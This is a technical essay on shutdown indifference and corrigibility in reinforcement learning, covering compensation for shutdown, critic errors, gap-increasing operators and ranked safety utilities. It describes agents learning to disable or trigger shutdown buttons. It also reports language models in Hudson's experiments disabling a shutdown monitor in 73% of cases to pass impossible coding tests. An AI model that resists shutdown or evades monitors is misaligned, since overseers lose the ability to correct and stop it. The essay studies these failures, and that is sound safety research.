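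Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often and stores the values in a table. A critic with shared parameters does not meet these assumptions. Interruptions change which states it sees during training, which may change where its errors fall and which actions it prefers. The guarantee also does not directly extend to groups of agents. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2017)*, agents that learn from each other's behaviour can pick up the effects of interruptions indirectly, even if each uses a method that is safe for a single agent.

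### Learning the difference directly

When an agent does need compensation, it may not have to estimate two large values. In the two-step pause, the agent loses a reward of 1 now and another on the next step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. Everything after that is the same whether or not the agent pauses, so it only needs to estimate these two rewards. If the critic predicts them with independent errors of 1%, their sum has an error of 0.014, a hundredth of the error from subtracting V₁ from V₀. This shortcut does not help with permanent shutdown, where the agent loses all its future reward.

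*Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (Cao and Zhou, 2024) develops a general method for learning differences between action values from recorded data. Many features of a state affect the value of every action equally, so the difference between two actions' values can be much simpler than either value. For example, someone setting a promotional price needs to know how sensitive customers are to price but may not need an accurate forecast of total demand.

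The method first estimates the action values and the probability with which the recorded policy took each action. It uses these estimates to remove the part of the outcome that does not depend on the choice of action, then fits the difference in value between actions to what remains. This reduces the effect of errors in the initial estimates. Under the method's assumptions, the error in the difference can fall as 1/√n with n recorded runs, even if the errors in the estimates for the current step fall only slightly faster than 1/n^(1/4). With 10,000 runs, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n^(1/4) is 0.1.

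One version of the method still requires errors in predicting future value to be nearly the same for both actions. Otherwise the errors do not cancel, just as they do not in V₀ − V₁. Another version drops this requirement, but its estimates are noisier.

Cao and Zhou compare actions under the same reward function and the same later policy, and they do not discuss shutdown. Applying their method to a pause would require enough recorded runs from similar states, both with and without a press. Applying it to a shutdown with its own reward function would require extending the method.

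### Evidence from trained agents

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent with a compensation computed from two learned values and measured the effect of errors in those values. The argument that such errors give the agent a reason to interfere is therefore derived from expected values, with support from Holtman's simulations of agents that plan without learning.

Hudson's experiments come closest to this case, but their design avoids subtracting one learned value from another. The agent can refuse changes to its goal without penalty. Its reward for an action is the critic's prediction of how much reward would follow if the agent refused all such changes, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it selects the action and does not plan for later rewards.

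The accepting and refusing versions of an action share the same prediction, so an error in it affects both equally, and the bonus determines which one the agent chooses. Errors do not cancel between different actions. If the agent can walk straight to its target or first take a detour to block shutdown requests, the critic still has to detect the value lost by taking the detour. This loss is an ordinary action gap, and a critic with large enough errors could miss it.

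Hudson tested the design in two small grid environments. In one, the agent had to reach a target past tiles that could trigger a shutdown. The agent was supposed to disable the unauthorised shutdown signal and leave the authorised one working. Agents trained with Hudson's design usually did. Standard actor-critic agents almost never did, even when Hudson gave them a small or large fixed reward for accepting updates or programmed them to accept every authorised update.

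In the other environment, the agent earned reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. A large fixed reward for updates worked almost as well overall as Hudson's design, but agents with this reward often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went to pick supervised fruit, which would trigger the update. A positive δ predicts this behaviour. Because Hudson chose the reward by hand, the result shows how excess compensation can affect a trained agent, but not how often a learned compensation would be too large.

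## What gap-increasing operators do for an indifferent agent

No published work appears to combine a gap-increasing operator with compensation for shutdown, so the results below are derived from the operator's limiting values rather than from experiments. They depend on who makes the choice. A human may decide whether to press the shutdown button, pausing may be one of the agent's own actions, or the agent may be able to influence a button whose press already brings compensation.

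### When a human decides on the press

If a human decides, the compensation is V₀ − V₁, a difference between two state values. The operators studied by Bellemare and colleagues leave the limiting state values unchanged and lower only the values of suboptimal actions. In the two-step pause, V₀ therefore stays at 100, V₁ at 98.01 and the compensation at 1.99, whatever the gap weight α. "Pressed" and "not pressed" have no action gap to widen, because the agent does not choose between them.

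The operator also does little to reduce errors in this difference. The best action still receives the ordinary Bellman update, so any error in that update carries over into the state value. If the two state values have independent errors of 1%, the residual incentive δ has a standard deviation of 1.40.

Wider gaps may also help indirectly, by reducing the overestimation of V₀. An agent that has stopped for good has no actions to compare, so V₁ has no matching overestimate and the whole overestimate of V₀ goes into δ. With two actions whose true values differ by 0.3, and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the overestimate averages 0.43. If advantage learning widens the gap to 3 without enlarging the errors, the average falls to 0.01.

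Gap-increasing operators may still change state values between the points of an interpolated grid. Suppose two neighbouring grid points are both worth 100, and a different action is best at each, by a margin of 1. Halfway between them, an ordinary critic values both actions at 99.5. If the operator widens the action gaps tenfold, the critic values both at 95. If shutdown has a fixed value of zero, the compensation at the midpoint drops by 4.5, although the agent's prospects have not changed.

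Munchausen learning, the softmax relative of advantage learning, also changes the state values. Vieillard and colleagues prove that it produces the same policies as a method that rewards randomness in the policy with weight (1 − α)τ, where τ is the temperature. With n actions, this can raise a state value by up to

(1 − α)τ ln n / (1 − γ)

With their settings of α = 0.9 and τ = 0.03, 18 actions and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.87. An agent that has shut down no longer receives this bonus, so compensation based on these values could exceed the lost task reward by up to 0.87. This compensation still makes an agent indifferent if it counts the bonus when it chooses, but not if it cares only about the task.

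### When pausing is one of the agent's actions

Now suppose the agent can pause itself for two steps. Working is worth 100 and pausing is worth 98.01, so the action gap is 1.99. A designer might compute the compensation from the critic as the value of the best action minus the value of pausing.

With α = 0.9, advantage learning stores the value of pausing as 100 − 1.99/0.1, or 80.1. The stored gap is 19.9, and a designer who uses it as the compensation gives the agent 17.91 too much. The agent looks indifferent according to the critic's stored values, since 80.1 + 19.9 is 100. But when the agent actually pauses, it receives 19.9 in compensation and then rewards worth 98.01, a total of 117.91. An agent that learns from the compensation it receives will start to seek pauses.

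The damage grows if the agent can pause again as soon as each pause ends. If the critic that sets the payment trains only on the task reward, the payment stays at 19.9. Pausing forever is then worth 19.9/(1 − 0.9801) = 1,000, ten times the value of working.

The designer can undo a known factor by multiplying the stored gap by 1 − α, since 0.1 × 19.9 is 1.99. This works only once the gap has finished growing. If the state values are already correct and the stored gap starts at zero, then after k updates it is

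19.9 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

After ten updates the stored gap is about 13, so the rescaled compensation is 1.30, which is 0.69 too low. The compensation comes within 0.1 of the correct amount after 29 updates.

The correction also assumes that the critic can store its targets accurately. A critic that captures only half of the gap in its targets ends with 0.91 times the true gap, or 1.81. Multiplying by 0.1 would reduce the compensation to 0.18, even though the unscaled figure was nearly right. A designer therefore needs to measure how much the gap has widened, for example in a test environment where the true values are known.

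In Munchausen learning, the limit on the logarithm term changes the correction the designer has to make. If we ignore the temperature, the settings used by Vieillard and colleagues turn a gap of 1.99 into 2.89, because the term can add at most 0.9 to the gap. The designer has to subtract 0.9 from the larger gap to get the right compensation of 1.99, since multiplying it by 0.1 would give only 0.29.

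### Operators without a fixed factor

The consistent Bellman operator divides the gap between each action's value and the best action's value by 1 − γP, where P is the probability that the action leads straight back to the same state. If γ is 0.99 and the state is worth 100, a one-step pause that changes nothing is worth 99, so the true gap is 1. Since P is 1 for the pause, the operator stores a gap of 100, which is the loss from pausing forever.

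To recover the true gap, the designer has to know P for this state and action. Suppose that 1% of pauses end in a different state of equal value, so P is 0.99 and the stored gap is about 50. A designer who assumed that P was 1 would divide by 100 and set the compensation at 0.50 instead of 1, so an error of one percentage point in P would halve it. On an interpolated grid, a weight that varies with position replaces P, and the operator uses the smaller of two targets, so dividing by one factor may not recover the gap.

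Persistent advantage learning sometimes stores the value of repeating an action instead of the advantage-learning value, so different true gaps can produce the same stored gap. With α = 0.9, it can turn a true gap of 0.5 into 5 if repeating the action would lose a lot of value, but it leaves a true gap of 5 unchanged if the action is the best one in the next state. A designer who sees only the stored gap cannot tell whether the compensation should be 0.5 or 5.

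The lazy operator does not produce a single stored gap. For the two-step pause with α = 0.9, it leaves any stored value between 80.1 and 98.01 unchanged, so the payment could be anything from 1.99 to 19.9, depending on the initial values in training.

All these operators preserve the state values when the critic is exact, so the designer can recover the true value of any action without an inverse, using one ordinary Bellman calculation from the state values. For the two-step pause, this gives 98.01. The calculation requires a model of what the pause does, or a second critic trained on ordinary targets. The compensation is then a difference between state values again, and the errors in those values remain.

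### When the agent can influence the button

In the remaining case, the agent is compensated whenever the button is pressed, and it chooses whether to make a press more or less likely. If the compensation is exact, the only action gap left is the value the agent loses by interfering with the button. A gap-increasing operator can help the critic rank leaving the button alone first, provided that the critic's errors do not grow with the gap.

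But the operator widens whatever gap it finds, including one that an incorrect compensation has created. Let k be the cost of interfering and Δ the resulting change in the probability of a press. Leaving the button alone is better by k − δΔ, and advantage learning stores this difference as

(k − δΔ) / (1 − α)

If k is 0.1, Δ is 0.5 and δ is 0.4, interfering is better by 0.1, and the operator widens this advantage to 1. Noise in an ordinary critic might sometimes have hidden such a small incentive, but the agent can act reliably on the widened one.

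Widening does not change the choice of a greedy agent with exact values, because the better action stays better. It does change the choice of a softmax agent, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(value/τ). Suppose the agent can press the button at no cost, δ is 0.1 and the temperature τ is 0.1. The odds in favour of pressing are

exp(0.1/0.1), or 2.7 to 1, with the true gap

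exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000 to 1, with the widened gap

Widening the action gap raises the probability of a press from 73% to 99.995%. If the compensation were exact and interfering carried a penalty of 0.1, widening the gap would instead raise the probability of leaving the button alone from 73% to 99.995%, making the agent much safer.

A residual incentive of this size can also be deliberate. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest leaving a small surplus in the payment so that the agent has a reason to keep it. In the pause example, their adjustment with ε = 0.001 adds 0.098. This surplus also gives the agent a reason to cause a press, and a softmax agent with widened gaps would act on it almost every time.

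The designer can restore the original odds by raising the temperature. Vieillard and colleagues' result implies that, in the long run, Munchausen learning acts like a softmax agent with temperature (1 − α)τ instead of τ. With α = 0.9, a temperature of 1 therefore gives the odds the designer expected at 0.1. No single temperature restores the odds for the consistent operator, because its factor differs between actions.

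If interfering doesn't reduce the agent's reward and the compensation is exact, the gap is zero, and multiplying it leaves it at zero. Hudson acknowledges a similar limit: the corrigibility transformation does not strictly discourage the agent from preventing updates in ways that lose it no reward. Hudson therefore recommends building the update system so that disrupting it always loses the agent at least a little reward.

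Hudson's bonus for accepting updates creates a gap on purpose, so widening it would help. With a bonus of 0.01 and a temperature of 0.1, a softmax agent favours accepting by only 1.1 to 1. Widening the gap tenfold raises this to 2.7 to 1. Hudson also tested the design on three language models by describing the goal in their prompts. The models had to pass impossible coding tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. They disabled the monitor in 73% of cases when told only to pass the tests, and in 1% when given Hudson's goal. The prompts contained no learned values, so this result is not evidence about gap size.

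### Why a small loss of reward is no comfort

Tiny gaps can still be harmful despite Farahmand's theorem. A wrong choice loses the agent no more reward than the gap, but that reward doesn't include the button's value to people.

Suppose that disabling the button costs people 1,000 on average, and that the critic's error in comparing the two actions is normal with a standard deviation of 1.40. For a single decision, the results are:

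| Reward the agent loses by interfering | Chance that it interferes | Agent's average loss | People's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.7% | 0.005 | 497 |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.05 | 472 |
| 1.4 | 16% | 0.22 | 159 |
| 4.2 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 1.3 |

When each interference reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 instead of 4.2, the agent loses about the same amount of reward overall, but people lose more than 300 times as much. If interfering doesn't reduce its reward, the agent can disable the button every time without losing any.

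To protect the button, designers need an action gap of more than twice the critic's largest error in every state where the agent could interfere. Exact indifference makes this harder because the gap then consists only of what the agent loses by interfering.

### Ranking utilities instead of balancing them

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design that creates a large gap deliberately. The agent has five separate utilities, in order of priority:

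1. Deference, which is +1 if the agent waits for human approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, which penalises actions that change what the agent could achieve on a range of other goals.
5. The ordinary task, whose utility must stay between −B and B.

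Such a ranking is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where a later letter matters only if the earlier ones are equal. Nayebi approximates it with a weighted sum whose weights, w₁ to w₅, are far enough apart that the safety utilities take priority. The designer never has to make two large values cancel.

With B = 1 and weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, waiting instead of acting without approval gains 20 from deference. At worst, it loses 12 from truthfulness, 5 from impact and 2 from the task, so waiting still scores at least 1 higher. If the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, similar calculations give a margin of 5 against lying and 0.5 against avoidable impact.

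In a single round, these margins work like action gaps. If the agent picks the option with the highest learned total, it will wait as long as errors in the total stay below 0.5, and it will avoid needless impact as long as they stay below 0.25. However, the weights magnify errors, so an error of 0.01 in the deference score changes the total by 0.1.

Nayebi also covers agents that plan imperfectly. If the agent's policy falls short of the best possible total by at most e and the learned total is wrong by at most ε, the probability of a safety failure is at most

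(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(e + 4ε)

where the Δs are now the three margins. In the example, with e and ε both 0.01, the bound is 16%. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the largest error in any situation. A critic with a small average error may not meet it.

### Ranked utilities over many rounds

The design is less secure when the agent adds up these utilities over time, because the deference utility can then bring back the incentive to resist shutdown that it was meant to remove. Suppose γ is 0.99, the human is about to refuse approval and shut the agent down, and the agent gets no deference score after shutdown. Waiting then gives a deference score of 1. Acting without approval gives −1 now, but if the agent can then wait for approval in every later round, it gets another 99. Acting without approval therefore scores 97 more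 on deference alone, and giving deference a larger weight only increases this advantage.

Nayebi's theorem for many rounds excludes such cases by requiring every margin to exceed

2Mγ / (1 − γ)

where M is the sum of the first four weights plus Bw₅. The margin for waiting is always below 2w₁, and therefore below 2M, so it cannot meet this condition when γ is ½ or more. Nayebi notes that a larger w₁ cannot solve this and suggests clipping the rewards. But clipping every round's total to the same range also limits the margin, so it does not help.

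Nayebi states that suitable weights can meet all three conditions when γ is below 1/3, if the smallest impact penalty is 1. The ranking itself appears to require a much lower limit on γ. The impact margin is less than w₄, while the weight conditions make M greater than 4.5w₄. The margin can therefore exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ) only if γ is below 0.1, which means the agent barely looks one step ahead.

The bound on failures grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.05, the error term is about 168,000 times as large for five rounds as for one. Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit overall also requires the lowest expected task utility under safe behaviour to be at least B, the maximum possible task utility. These are limits of the proof, and an agent outside them would not necessarily misbehave.

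### Strict priority and learned scores

A strict ranking avoids the choice of weights. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) first considers a finite bonus for following the human's shutdown instruction. The bonus has to exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying, so it must grow with the number of tasks. If disobeying can gain the agent up to 1 per task, a thousand tasks need a bonus above 1,000. A critic that stores the total would then have to detect a difference of 0.1 between two ways of doing a task when the total includes a bonus ten thousand times as large, which is the original action-gap problem.

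An infinite bonus would make every obedient option equally good, and the agent could no longer choose between ways of doing its task. Benavoli and colleagues therefore keep two scores. The agent compares its options by whether they follow the instruction, and uses the task score only to break ties. It therefore shuts down when the human asks, however much task reward it would lose, and has no reason to shut itself down otherwise.

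This solution depends on an error-free score for obedience. Benavoli and colleagues assume that noise in the human's judgements affects only the task score, which they consider reasonable because a shutdown instruction is easy to understand. If the agent has to learn the obedience score, two equally obedient options might score 1.000 and 0.999. Strict priority would then make the agent choose the first option even if its task score were far lower. Widening the gap between the obedience scores would not help, because the true gap is zero.

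Designers could instead treat every score above some threshold as good enough. An error of 0.001 would then rarely matter, but learning would be harder. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives learning algorithms that provably converge to optimal policies for ranked objectives. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the Bellman optimality equation no longer holds when thresholds are added, so extensions of Q-learning to such problems lose its theoretical guarantees.
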